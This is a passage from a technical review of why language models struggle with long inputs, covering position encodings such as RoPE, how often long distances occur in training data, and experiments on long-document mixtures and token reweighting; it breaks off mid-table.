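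Experiments with ordinary training confirmed the general pattern. In one task, models had to detect whether a string contained all 15 letters of an alphabet, and the test strings were five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, fewer but longer strings often gave higher accuracy. The constants in the bounds are too large to predict how real models will behave, but the bounds support one part of the data explanation, which is that short sequences can leave out evidence that long ones contain, and that adding more short sequences is a poor substitute for long ones.

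### Different tokens in short and long sequences

A training length can be sufficient only if long sequences also resemble short ones. Izzo and colleagues prove a version of their one-layer result for average error. It assumes that each sequence has its own token frequencies, generated in the same way at every length. They show with a counterexample that some assumption of this kind is necessary.

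Suppose that sequences of up to 10,000 tokens contain only the letters *a* to *m*, and longer ones only *n* to *z*. A model trained on sequences of up to 9,999 tokens has perfect data on *a* to *m* but never sees *n* to *z*, so it is no better prepared for those letters than a model trained on sequences of up to 100 tokens. The switch could also come at a million tokens, so no bound based on the model or the task can give a training length that is always sufficient. The argument still holds approximately if *n* to *z* are very rare in short sequences rather than absent.

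The counterexample is consistent with the earlier bound, which requires a close match on every possible short string, including strings of *n* to *z* that rarely occur. Ordinary training only reduces average error on the strings in the training data, so a model can have a low average error at every trained length and still fail on longer sequences, even if its architecture handles length perfectly. Real corpora are less extreme than the counterexample because short and long documents share most of their vocabulary.

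### Tasks that depend on only a few tokens

Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove more generally that a learned function will make errors on some distribution of inputs at a new length unless it is close to the correct function on every input of that length. They then look for conditions on the data that prevent this. In their model, each output depends on only *k* earlier tokens, and all the other tokens are independent background noise. An idealised form of attention, which scores groups of *k* tokens instead of single ones, then generalises to longer sequences if *k* stays the same.

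The proof also requires the *k* tokens to lie within a fixed distance of one another, which must be the same in training and testing. The training length must be at least four times that distance. Nevermann and Gros broke the fixed-distance condition when they lengthened the delay. Golowich and colleagues show that dropping this condition, or any other main assumption, can make generalisation fail. The theorem therefore covers longer inputs with more irrelevant text, but not longer dependencies.

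The researchers tested the role of *k* with a parity task, in which the model had to tell whether the sum of the bits marked by special tokens was odd or even. The models used RoPE and trained on sequences of 20 to 50 tokens, with gaps in the position numbering so that training covered larger distances. Models trained with up to eight marked bits were almost perfectly accurate at lengths up to 500 when the test also had at most eight. With more marked bits, accuracy dropped quickly, even at trained lengths. A model can therefore fail because the number of relevant tokens is new, even when all the positions appeared in training.

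Position coupling is one way to relax the distance condition. It gives related tokens the same position number. For string reversal, the input tokens might be numbered 1, 2, 3 and the output tokens 3, 2, 1, so that each output token shares a number with the token it copies, however far apart they are. Golowich and colleagues had the model predict these numbers itself in a task that required following chains of variable assignments. After training on up to 60 tokens, the model still had good accuracy at about three times that length, whereas accuracy was much lower without the coupling.

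Language seems to be sparse in a similar sense. The team trained a model on web text with a context of 64 tokens, using position gaps in the last 30% of training. Its perplexity fell from 17.59 with 64 tokens of context to 14.74 with 128, close to the 14.49 of a model trained with a context of 128. When they hid all but five of the oldest 64 tokens, roughly the whole improvement remained. But they chose those five by checking which tokens mattered most for predicting the correct next token, so the test may understate how many tokens a model needs in practice.

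### Counting from the end of a list

Pretrained models can fail to find an item by its position even in a list of 20 items or fewer, where neither the positions nor the distances are new. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for, say, the third letter from the start of a list or the second from the end. Every question included three worked examples to show the format. With lists of 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5 was right 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 22.9% and 5.8%. Asked for the second-to-last letter in a list of four, Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, was wrong 27% of the time.

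The models had much less trouble counting the items. The three Qwen3.5 models, from smallest to largest, gave the right length in 78%, 96% and 100% of cases. Allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning before answering raised the average score of the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 63% to 94%, but it did little for the small models or lowered their scores slightly.

To test whether training could fix the weakness, Zhang and colleagues built about 70,000 examples that emphasised counting backwards and counting from another item. They fine-tuned models with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Scores on the list questions improved in all four model families. On a separate test of Python list expressions, Qwen3.5-4B's score rose from 32.2% to 70.8%. Its accuracy at indexing from the end rose from 17% to 71%, but its accuracy at using one list item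 as the index of another reached only 44%. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the overall Python score only to 36.2%, although that run covered a fifth of the data and used different settings.

The improvement is only weak evidence that pretraining text contains too few questions of this kind, because targeted practice can improve a skill whatever made it weak. The researchers also did not count how often backward references occur in pretraining data. They suggest another cause. As a model reads a list, it can label each item with its number from the start, then use that label directly to answer a question about the third item. To count from the end, it must also find the last item and subtract, which may be hard with RoPE. A causal transformer can't label items from the end as it reads them, because it hasn't yet processed the rest of the list.

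The fine-tuning results give this second explanation some support. Of the list questions the team generated for training, 70% counted backwards and 30% forwards, yet accuracy was still 99% for indexing from the start of a Python list and only 71% for indexing from the end. However, the balance of forward and backward counting in the earlier pretraining data is unknown, so part of the gap could still come from pretraining. A clearer test would train models from scratch on equal numbers of forward and backward questions. If the gap remained, a shortage of backward questions could not be the whole explanation.

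## Rare long distances and the usable part of the context window

A model can also fail at distances that occurred only rarely in its training data. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as the reason many open models cannot use their whole context window. For example, Llama 3.1 70B accepts 128,000 tokens, but it passed RULER, a set of 13 synthetic tasks with long inputs, only up to 64,000. Most open models of the time passed only at lengths below half their training length.

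A model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still passes a stated test. A model passes RULER at a given length if it beats Llama 2's score on 4,000-token inputs. A stricter pass mark would give the same model a shorter effective length, so figures from different tests are not directly comparable.

### Counting pairs of tokens at each distance

A sequence of five tokens contains three pairs that are two places apart: the first and third tokens, the second and fourth, and the third and fifth. In general, a sequence *s* of |*s*| tokens contains |*s*| − *i* pairs at distance *i*, or none if it is too short. The position frequency of distance *i* is the sum of these counts over all training sequences:

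*f*(*i*) = Σ max(|*s*| − *i*, 0).

Even a sequence that fills the context window has few token pairs at long distances. A 2,048-token sequence has 2,048 pairs at distance 0 (each token with itself), 1,024 at distance 1,024 and one at distance 2,047. Of its 2,048 × 2,049 / 2 = 2,098,176 pairs, 1,024 × 1,025 / 2 = 524,800 (25.0%) are at distance 1,024 or more, and 512 × 513 / 2 = 131,328 (6.3%) are at distance 1,536 or more.

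An and colleagues measured the same shares in SlimPajama, a public training corpus of 627 billion tokens, after cutting long documents into pieces of 2,048 tokens. The shares were under 20% and under 5%. About a fifth of the sequences were between 256 and 512 tokens long, and another fifth were close to 2,048 because long documents produced many full-length pieces. If lengths were spread evenly from 1 to 2,048, the shares would be about 12.5% and 1.6%.

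By these numbers, short documents cause only a small part of the imbalance at this window length. Most of it is arithmetic and would remain even if every document were as long as a novel. The paper calls the distribution left-skewed because most of its mass lies at the left of the plot, though statisticians would call it right-skewed.

The formula *f*(*i*) also gives the number of training tokens with at least *i* tokens of context, because a token has another token *i* places back exactly when at least *i* tokens come before it in its sequence. A shortage of long distances is therefore the same as a shortage of tokens with long contexts.

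The count gives every pair equal weight, although most tokens 1,500 places apart are unrelated. In the experiments by Nevermann and Gros, every training sequence contained all the tested distances, yet models failed when they had to retrieve a number from a distance that was unfamiliar for that task. A more informative count would include only pairs in which the earlier token helps to predict the later one, but document lengths alone aren't enough to calculate it.

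### Two training runs

To test whether position frequency limits effective context length, An and colleagues trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, one with a context window of 2,048 tokens and the other with 4,096. Each was trained on a trillion tokens of SlimPajama. Every 10 billion tokens, they measured effective length with a four-needle test. They hid four six-digit numbers at various places in a long text made of Paul Graham's essays, then asked the model for them at the end. The model had to return at least two. They lengthened the input in steps of 128 tokens until the model failed, running 500 trials at each length.

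Both models reached an effective length of 1,024 after about 300 billion training tokens. The model with the longer window then improved faster, reaching 1,400 after 400 billion tokens, while the other needed about a trillion. The two growth curves matched much more closely when the researchers plotted effective length against position frequency, the number of times a distance of that length had occurred in training. For example, both models reached 1,280 when distance 1,280 had occurred about 100 billion times.

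Two runs are weak evidence for a general rule. Within each run, *f*(1,280) grows in proportion to the number of tokens seen, so it would correlate with any skill that improves with training. Only the comparison between runs separates frequency from total training, but the runs also differ in window length. An input of 1,400 tokens fills about two-thirds of one model's window and a third of the other's. The result also can't separate the effect of training at long distances from that of training with long contexts, since *f*(*i*) counts both.

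A hundred billion occurrences is also hard to call rare. If frequency matters in the way the paper proposes, the relevant count is probably the number of useful pairs, which would be far smaller than the raw count.

Larger models fail where the explanation predicts. Across 13 public models, failures on the four-needle test were most common when the needle was in the first third of the input, farthest from the question. Llama 3.1 8B became much less accurate beyond a distance of about 90,000 tokens. Models can favour some parts of an input for other reasons, so the location of the failures does not establish their cause. The researchers also could not calculate position frequencies for Llama 3.1, because the sequence lengths in its six stages of long-context training are not public.

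### Replacing rare distances with common ones

If rare distances cause the failures, a model should improve when common distances take their place. An and colleagues designed STRING to do this while the model is running, without further training. In an input of nine tokens, the last token is at these distances from the first token, the second and so on up to itself:

8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.

STRING drops the three rarest distances, 8, 7 and 6. It then moves the remaining six three places to the left to fill the gap, while the three nearest tokens keep their original distances. The row becomes:

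5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1, 0.

The token three places back now has distance 0, as if it were the current token. To prevent this, STRING adds a small constant *W*, the local window, to every shifted distance, so that the nearest neighbours remain the nearest. With *m* for the position of the token being processed, *n* for the earlier token and *S* for the size of the shift, the model uses the distance

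- *m* − *n* if *m* − *n* < *S*
- *m* − *n* − *S* + *W* if *m* − *n* ≥ *S*.

The paper gives the condition for the second case as *m* ≥ *n* − *S*. Every pair a language model compares meets this condition, since *n* is never larger than *m*, so it would shift the nearest neighbours as well. The worked example matches *m* − *n* ≥ *S* instead.

In the main tests, *S* was a third of the training length and *W* was 128. For Llama 3.1, distances from about 42,000 upwards became 128 to about 86,000. Some distant tokens therefore share a distance with much nearer ones, and the model has to tell them apart by content. Scores still improved on three benchmarks. The table gives the four-needle results at each model's training length and the other results at 128,000 tokens.

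| Test | Model | Normal RoPE | With STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four needles | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| Four needles | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 46.4 | 52.5 |
| InfiniteBench | Llama 3.1 70B | 45.3 | 56.9 |

STRING raised the effective length of the two largest models from 64,000 to 100,000 tokens, as measured by RULER's pass mark. Its gains on InfiniteBench, which mixes realistic and synthetic tasks, are less broad than they appear from the averages and come mostly from retrieval. Llama 3.1 70B's score for retrieving the value stored under a given key rose from 2.2 to 76.1, which accounts for 71% of its total gain over nine tasks. Its scores on the other eight rose by 3.9 points on average.

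Older methods that also avoid the longest distances did not do nearly as well. An and colleagues configured three of them, ReRoPE, Self-Extend and DCA, as if the training length were two-thirds of its real value. On the four-needle test they averaged between 67.3 and 73.1, against 67.8 for normal RoPE, and none of them improved Llama 3.1 8B on RULER. Avoiding rare distances is evidently not enough. The older methods lose some detail about position, which may have cancelled the benefit. ReRoPE, for instance, gives every token past a cut-off the same distance, and Self-Extend gives one position to a whole group of tokens.

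Another group, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), reproduced the improvement in *LaMPE*. With STRING, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B raised its average score on seven InfiniteBench tasks from 54.80 to 60.72, and nearly two-thirds of the gain again came from looking up keys. The group's own method, which compresses distances by an amount that depends on input length and keeps the distances in order, reached 62.85.

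Zhang and colleagues also varied how much of the trained range of distances Llama 2 and Llama 3 could use when reading books. For the shorter inputs they tried, perplexity was lowest when the model used only part of the range and rose again as the range approached the full window, as expected if models handle the longest trained distances badly. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) restates the explanation as a lemma and repeats the SlimPajama percentages, which adds no independent evidence.

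### Rotation as a rival cause

Smaller distances also mean smaller rotations, so STRING could help because RoPE works badly at long distances, regardless of how often they occur in training. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) had made a similar argument a few months earlier. RoPE's base sets how fast its coordinate pairs turn, and a larger base makes most of them turn more slowly. The paper argues that each context length requires a minimum base, below which a model can keep a low perplexity but lose the ability to retrieve distant information.

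Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, describe two conflicting requirements for a rotary attention score. It should rank a relevant token above an irrelevant one wherever they appear, and it should change when a token moves by one position. Fast-turning pairs help with the second requirement. In Llama 3, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens, so a shift of one position changes its contribution noticeably. But over such a window the fast pairs' combined contribution fluctuates like random noise, and at some distances it can rank "chair" above "France" for the query "country".

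Slow pairs keep the ranking of tokens stable, but their contribution to the score hardly changes when a token moves one place. The slowest pair in Llama 3 completes only about a hundredth of a turn over the same window. As the window grows, more pairs turn often enough to behave like noise. Wu and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, any fixed comparison between two tokens has a maximum context length. Beyond it, either the ranking reverses at more than a chosen share of distances, or a shift of one place never changes the score by a chosen minimum amount.

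The proof covers one comparison in one attention head, but a model has many heads, and some could specialise in content while others track position. The proof also takes the query and key vectors as given. Training produces those vectors, so the data can still affect how close a model comes to the limit.

Wu and colleagues rescaled the fast pairs of existing models without further training, which improved results by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed rankings and retrieval tasks from insensitivity to position. As with STRING, these gains don't establish the cause of the failures, because rescaling could either correct a flaw in RoPE or compensate for weights trained on too few long-distance examples.

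*The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (2025) describes another drawback of rotation. In a controlled experiment, RoPE made some dimensions in an attention head nearly useless for long-distance retrieval, and in three language models those dimensions did not help with questions about long texts. The paper treats this as a separate problem from any shortage of long training sequences, though a model could have both.

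Frequency and rotation may be parts of one explanation. In *Effective Length Extrapolation via Dimension-Wise Positional Embeddings Manipulation*, Lu, Zhao, An and colleagues (2025) changed distances separately for different groups of coordinate pairs in Llama 3 8B, whose training length is 8,000 tokens. The fastest and slowest groups still worked at distances beyond that length, but accuracy collapsed when the middle groups were given distances beyond it.

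All the pairs had trained on the same distances, so the frequency of distances alone can't explain why only some of them failed, but the frequency of angles might. Within the training length, a fast pair passes through every angle many times, and the slowest pair hardly rotates at any distance. A pair of intermediate speed reaches angles at long distances that training seldom or never produced. Li reports that LongRoPE2, a method for extending context windows, is based on a related idea, that training contains too few long-distance examples to train the slower pairs fully.

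Lu and colleagues then remapped distances only in the pairs that contribute most to each head's attention. Llama 3.1 70B's score on RULER at 128,000 tokens rose from 66.41 to 86.39, a larger gain than STRING's. Training models with different position encodings on the same documents would test the two causes more clearly. If a model without RoPE lost accuracy at the same distances, rotation could not be the main cause.

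### Giving long contexts more weight in training

A test can also keep the encoding fixed and change only the amount of training on long contexts. An and colleagues left this to future work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Where Does Long-Context Supervision Actually Go?* Their models trained on packed windows of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, with a mask that kept attention within each document. In the 16,000-token windows, 72.6% of the training loss came from tokens with fewer than 4,000 tokens of their own document before them. If each window held a single document, that share would be about 25%. In windows this long, short documents cause most of the shortage of long-context training, unlike in SlimPajama at 2,048 tokens.

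The researchers continued training two versions of each of seven Qwen and Llama models, on the same data in the same order. One version used the ordinary loss. The other gave tokens with long contexts 15% more weight on average, with the largest increases for the rarest context lengths. In the 16,000-token windows, this raised the share of the loss due to contexts of 4,000 tokens or more by only 2.9 percentage points, from 27.4% to 30.3%.

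Although the change was small, the reweighted model did better in all 28 comparisons, which covered two benchmarks at trained and untrained lengths. The gains varied greatly. On RULER at trained lengths, Llama 3.2 3B rose from 57.96 to 75.87, while Qwen2.5 7B rose only from 87.58 to 88.67. Average scores on ordinary short questions hardly changed.

Further runs with Llama 3.1 8B help to identify what mattered. The benchmark was NoLiMa, whose questions share few words with the passage that answers them, so a model can't find the passage by matching words. At trained lengths, the researchers measured these changes from ordinary training:

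- −0.41 points when the same amount of extra weight went to random tokens
- +1.34 when it depended on a token's place in the packed window
- +4.38 when all tokens with long contexts in their own document got the same extra weight
- +5.73 with the full method.

A token's late position in the window helps little if its document has only just begun. Zhu and colleagues also compared the models' answers with and without the relevant evidence. The reweighted model made more use of evidence thousands of tokens away and about the same use of nearby evidence.

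This comparison is the strongest support for the data explanation, because both versions used the same encoding and the same text. It does not show that the distance between particular tokens is what matters, since the reweighted tokens also had longer inputs. It covers only continued training on 500 million tokens per stage, not training from scratch.

More long examples do not always help, however. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) compared two sets of training examples for models that read documents as images. One set kept the natural lengths of a pool of 32- to 50-page documents, and the other contained more examples close to 128,000 tokens. The natural mix did as well or better throughout, which suggests that accuracy does not simply rise with the frequency of the longest distances. The paper's explanation is that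 a model needs practice at many positions and many distances between text and image. Another possible explanation is that the natural mix already contained enough long examples.

Training on longer sequences is the simplest way to make long distances more frequent, but it can make a model worse on short inputs. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of books, changing only the context window, from 512 to 32,768 tokens. Accuracy on short tests of language understanding and factual knowledge was highest with windows of about 2,048 tokens, and next-token prediction was best at about 8,192. Both got worse with longer windows in models of every size.

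Uzunoglu and colleagues argue that a model with plenty of useful text in its context has less need to store knowledge in its weights. Another possible cause is position frequency, because short contexts become rare as the window grows. Every token in a 512-token window has a short context, but in a full window of 32,768 tokens, fewer than 2% of tokens have under 512 tokens before them. The decline disappeared in a control that kept the sequences long but removed the long-range context. This result fits both explanations, because the control also gives the model more practice at predicting from nearby text.

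### The gap in current models

The finding that open models use less than half of their training length comes from 2024. In the same comparison, GPT-4 scored 81.2 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, below the pass mark of 85.6. Context windows have grown since then. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, has a window of a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (Max, Default Fallback) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index ranks the model first, but the index combines nine evaluations into a single number, which does not show how accuracy changes with input length.

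Tests of long inputs also tend to stop far short of the largest windows. *HELM Long Context*, a Stanford leaderboard by Mai and Attia, compares ten models with windows of 300,000 to 10 million tokens on five tasks, including questions about novels and a search for one of several near-identical requests in a long conversation. It leaves out inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, counted by the spaces between words, so that every model can read every input. Even a perfect score on such a test would not show how well a model uses the remaining nine-tenths or so of a window ten times as long.

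It is therefore uncertain how much of a million-token window the leading models can use, and the 2024 figure is a poor guide. The gains from rescaling Qwen3-8B show that smaller open models still have room for improvement. Some newer designs, such as Reflection AI's Beam, use RoPE only over short distances. STRING would have no rare rotary distances to replace in such a model, but the model's training data could still contain too few long contexts.

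## Long documents as an unrepresentative sample of text

Counting the token pairs at each distance ignores what kind of text they come from. Few kinds of document run to tens of thousands of tokens, so a training set can contain plenty of long contexts and still be unrepresentative at late positions. Tokens deep in a document are fewer than early ones and also come from a narrower range of text.

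### Which sources are long

In SlimPajama, the corpus in which An and colleagues counted distances, document length depends heavily on source. *Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that books and code are its longest documents, followed by ArXiv papers, while web pages tend to be short. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) reports that books, which make up 4.5% of the corpus, supply about 59% of the tokens in documents of at least 64,000 tokens. C4, a collection of web pages, makes up 15% of the corpus but supplies less than 0.2% of those tokens.

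These figures depend on what counts as a document. When each GitHub file is a separate document, code has a twelfth as many of these tokens as books. When Gao and colleagues used a larger code collection and joined each repository's files into one document, code had three times as many as books.

Typical document lengths also differ widely between sources. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* gives a median of 244 tokens for a web corpus and 77,297 for a corpus of books. In the data that Gao and colleagues used for short documents, 64% of ArXiv papers were longer than 8,000 tokens, compared with 0.3% of pages from the web corpus FineWeb. Suppose a model reads 1,000 such pages and 10 such papers, one at a time. Papers supply 1% of the first tokens, but they make up about two-thirds of the documents that continue past 8,000 tokens and three-quarters of those that continue past 16,000.

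Some subjects have no documents at the longest lengths. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) sorted about 21 million long documents into nine groups by length, from 4,000 to a million tokens, and aimed for a similar number of tokens in each. The mathematics sources supplied two documents for the 128,000-token group and none for the longer groups. The model's window extends to a million tokens, but its training included almost no mathematics in the last seven-eighths of that window.

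A model can pick up the style of the text that fills its long training examples. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), long reasoning traces dominated the longest training examples for Mellum2, a model that also completes code in programming editors. This pushed the model towards reasoning-style answers, so the developers reduced the share of reasoning traces.

The mix of long text has also changed over time. Books were about 15% of the Pile, an open corpus from 2020, and 0.2% of Dolma in 2024, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*. Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, has no books source. What a model learns from positions deep in a sequence therefore depends on the year of its corpus as well as on its training length.

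### What packing changes and what it leaves alone

Packing weakens the link between content and absolute position. *Moby-Dick* without its chapter headings is 283,267 tokens long, and windows of 8,192 tokens cut it into 35 pieces. A sentence from the last chapter can land at position 10 or position 8,000, depending on where the cuts fall. A short web page can start at position 6,000, after another page. Over a large corpus, every position in the window gets nearly the same mixture of sources.

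As in the ten-document example, joining documents does not change how deep each token is in its own document or how far apart that document's tokens are. Tokens that follow 6,000 tokens of their own document still come from books, papers and code.

Cutting a document into windows changes these quantities only by removing the largest ones. Tokens of *Moby-Dick* more than 8,191 places apart never appear in the same window, and the model is in effect trained on 35 documents, nearly all of which begin in the middle of the story.

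For its Beam model, Reflection AI masks attention between documents and restarts the position count at each boundary, which ties position to depth again. It cuts long documents at different random points in each pass over the data and scatters the pieces through the training set, so a passage from a book can appear at one depth in one pass and another in the next. However, its packed sequences are 16,000 tokens long, and moving the cuts doesn't create distances longer than that.

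Gao and colleagues found that masking attention between documents had a small benefit. It raised the average score from 53.6 to 54.6 on long tasks and from 64.9 to 65.5 on short tasks. The gain on long tasks came mainly from ranking search results. Scores fell slightly on looking up values in a long list and on learning from examples in the input.

### Pythia's predictions at three window offsets

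If a model learned separately at each position in its training window, even a well-mixed window would leave traces in its predictions. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (July 2026) tested this on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Their training data and its exact order are public.

An empirical next-token distribution is a table of counts. If a string *s* occurs 200 times in the training data and the word "the" follows it 50 times, the distribution gives "the" a probability of 0.25:

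*p*(*x* | *s*) = count(*s* followed by *x*) / count(*s*).

Pythia's windows hold 2,048 tokens. Giving the model a short string with nothing before it matches training only where that string began a window, because anywhere else other text came first. The study therefore counted strings separately at three starting positions: the start of a window (offset 0), one token later (offset 1) and halfway through (offset 1,024). It compared each set of counts with the model's predictions using total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

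The distances were nearly the same at all three offsets, across model sizes and throughout training. As a check, the study trained a model for 1,000 steps on only two batches of data. That model matched the counts at offset 0 far better than those at offset 1, and the distance at offset 1,024 was close to the maximum. The method can therefore detect a dependence on window position.

This null result is evidence against one version of the position explanation, in which a model learns separate next-word statistics for different positions in the training window, so that what it learns from a phrase at position 1,024 helps little at position 1. Pythia evidently applies what it learns at one position to others. The result does not apply to the failures with learned absolute position vectors, because Pythia uses RoPE.

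The result also doesn't bear on depth, distance or input length. The test strings were only 1 to 64 tokens long. The windows cut the corpus at arbitrary points, so the text at the three offsets is of the same kind, and the test contained no shift in content that could make the model fail.

### Comparing data for context extension

Developers usually train a model on short sequences first and lengthen its window in a later stage. Researchers can therefore vary the long documents in that stage while starting from the same model. Fu and colleagues did this with Llama 2 7B, training each version on 5 billion tokens of SlimPajama packed into windows of 80,000 tokens. One version used the original mixture. Another used a mixture that raised the share of long sequences within every source from about 30% to about 70%, without changing the balance between sources. Others used mixtures that favoured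 books, code or ArXiv papers.

Favouring books lowered the loss on books by 0.175 in the first 4,000 tokens, but raised the loss on code by 0.029 and on StackExchange questions and answers by 0.021. Fu and colleagues treat changes above 0.01 as significant. Favouring longer documents within each source did not raise the loss on any source by that much. Beyond 4,000 tokens, no mixture raised the loss on any source by more than 0.002, so unbalanced mixtures did harm only in short contexts.

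The models trained on the original mixture and the lengthened one had very similar losses, but the model trained on the lengthened mixture was much better at finding a sentence hidden in a long text. It scored 88.0 on this test and 43.3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions used to check performance on short inputs.

Gao and colleagues separated the kind of text from its length more cleanly. They trained Llama 3 8B on 5 billion tokens, 60% of them long and 40% short, and changed only the source of the long part. Every long example was a piece of a single document and filled the whole 64,000-token window. All versions had the same number of tokens at each depth and the same number of token pairs at each distance, so position frequency can't explain any difference between them.

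The next table gives their results and those of a later experiment by Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Which Long Documents Matter?* The long-task scores come from HELMET, a collection of tests that includes recall, ranking and question answering. The two groups used different parts of HELMET and different short tasks, so scores are comparable only within one experiment.

| Experiment | Long documents | Long tasks | Short tasks |
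|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | Web pages | 50.9 | 66.5 |
| | ArXiv papers | 51.4 | 67.5 |
| | Code repositories | 52.3 | 65.9 |
| | Books | 53.8 | 65.5 |
| | Books and code | 54.6 | 65.5 |
| Jia and colleagues, Qwen2.5 3B | None, only packed short documents | 49.4 | 60.0 |
| | Random long documents | 50.7 | 59.8 |
| | Selected long documents | 55.3 | 59.8 |

The best source also depended on the task. Training on code gave the highest score for looking up values (99.2, against 94.9 for books) but the lowest for learning a classification task from examples in the input (61.2, against 72.2). An average across tasks would not show this difference, and a developer who tested only retrieval would choose code.

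With the same model and amount of data, the mixture Gao and colleagues chose scored higher than the one Fu and colleagues recommended, by 54.6 to 51.8 on long tasks and 65.5 to 64.1 on short ones. The two mixtures scored almost the same on looking up values, the task closest to the hidden-sentence test that Fu and colleagues had used to judge their data.

Long-task scores were highest with 60% long documents, and training only on long ones reduced them after the models had also learned to follow instructions. Perplexity on the last part of long books kept improving as the share of long documents increased, so a better loss at late positions did not mean that the models used long inputs better.

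Jia and colleagues studied which long documents help, choosing from documents of at least 128,000 tokens. They used a scoring model to find "key tokens", which the model predicts much more easily when it is given distant text as well as the nearest few thousand tokens. They kept documents in which more than 5% of the tokens were key tokens. In the runs in the second half of the table, 66% of the 10 billion training tokens were short documents and only the other 34% changed. Randomly chosen long documents added 1.3 points over short documents alone, and selected ones added 5.9.

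In separate runs on long data alone, selecting documents mainly improved retrieval. At 128,000 tokens, the score for looking up values was 83.5 with selected documents and 62.8 with random ones, while the score for answering questions about long documents hardly changed. Choosing documents by perplexity, by how well they compress or by asking a language model to judge them did no better than choosing at random.

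This is consistent with the suspicion that raw pair counts are the wrong measure. The random and selected documents had the same number of long-distance pairs, but distant text was useful in more places in the selected ones. Selection also helped other models at windows of 256,000 tokens, raising the average RULER score of Qwen3 8B from 85.61 to 87.08 and that of Olmo 3 7B from 65.68 to 72.99. Olmo's average on short tasks fell by 0.23 points.

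Jia and colleagues also compared random long documents with shorter ones packed into windows of the same size. The scores were close on inputs of 8,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the long documents led by about 2.5 points on HELMET and 3.3 on RULER. Filling a long window is evidently not enough, but the two sets differ in depth, distance and kind of text, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters most.

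Results like these do not always hold for another model. The developers of Mellum2 tried the long-document mixture that Ai2, a research institute, had made for Olmo 3. Adding it to their own data lowered RULER scores by 2 to 3 points at every length, with the same model and settings. Most of the mixtures they tried gave similar scores.

The architecture may be part of the reason. OlmPool is a set of 26 models from Ai2 and its partners, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues trained every model on the same 140 billion tokens and then on the same 10 billion tokens of long-context data, in the same order. Only the architecture and the length of the early training sequences varied. The models performed similarly on short text, but their HELMET scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

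That spread of 26.5 points is about seven times the gap between the best and worst sources in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, though the two studies used different tasks and lengths. No single design choice caused the spread. Limiting some layers' attention to nearby tokens lowered the score by 1.1 points in one model, but by an average of 9 points when groups of attention heads also shared their keys and values. Doubling the early training length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the only change that affects which distances a model trains on, raised the score by only one or two points.

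OlmPool shows that a poor long-context score is weak evidence of poor long-context data. It can't show that data is unimportant, because Bertsch and colleagues did not vary it. The Llama 3 design was among the best in the pool, and much of the research on data mixtures has used Llama models.

### Giving more weight to tokens that need distant context

Instead of choosing documents, a developer can choose tokens within them. Zhu and colleagues gave extra weight to tokens with long contexts, whether or not the prediction depended on the distant part. Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, estimate that dependence for each token. They compute its loss with 8,000 tokens of context and again with 32,000, and take the absolute difference *d*. In a sequence of *N* tokens, token *i* then gets the weight

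*w*ᵢ = λ + (1 − λ) · *N* · *d*ᵢ / Σ *d*ⱼ.

The weights add up to *N*, as in ordinary training, where each weight is 1. The setting λ controls how close the weights stay to 1.

Their example is a passage from *One Hundred Years of Solitude* that mentions Melquíades, a character who last appeared 10,000 tokens earlier. The table shows four tokens from the passage, treated as the whole sequence, with λ = 0.75, as in the main experiments. The differences add up to 1.49.

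| Token | Loss, short context | Loss, long context | Difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "inspired" | 8.49 | 8.75 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| "one" | 4.40 | 4.54 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| "Mel" | 4.84 | 3.76 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| "ades" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

"Mel", the start of the name, gets the most weight because the earlier mention makes it easier to predict. After most of the name, "ades" is easy to predict with either context. A stricter version of the method gives zero weight to all tokens except those with the largest differences.

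Helm and colleagues used these weights to extend Llama 3 8B from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, training on old novels and other books. They computed the losses for the comparison using either the model itself with a shortened context or a frozen copy of the original model. LongBench is a set of tasks that mostly use real documents.

| Training loss | LongBench | RULER | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
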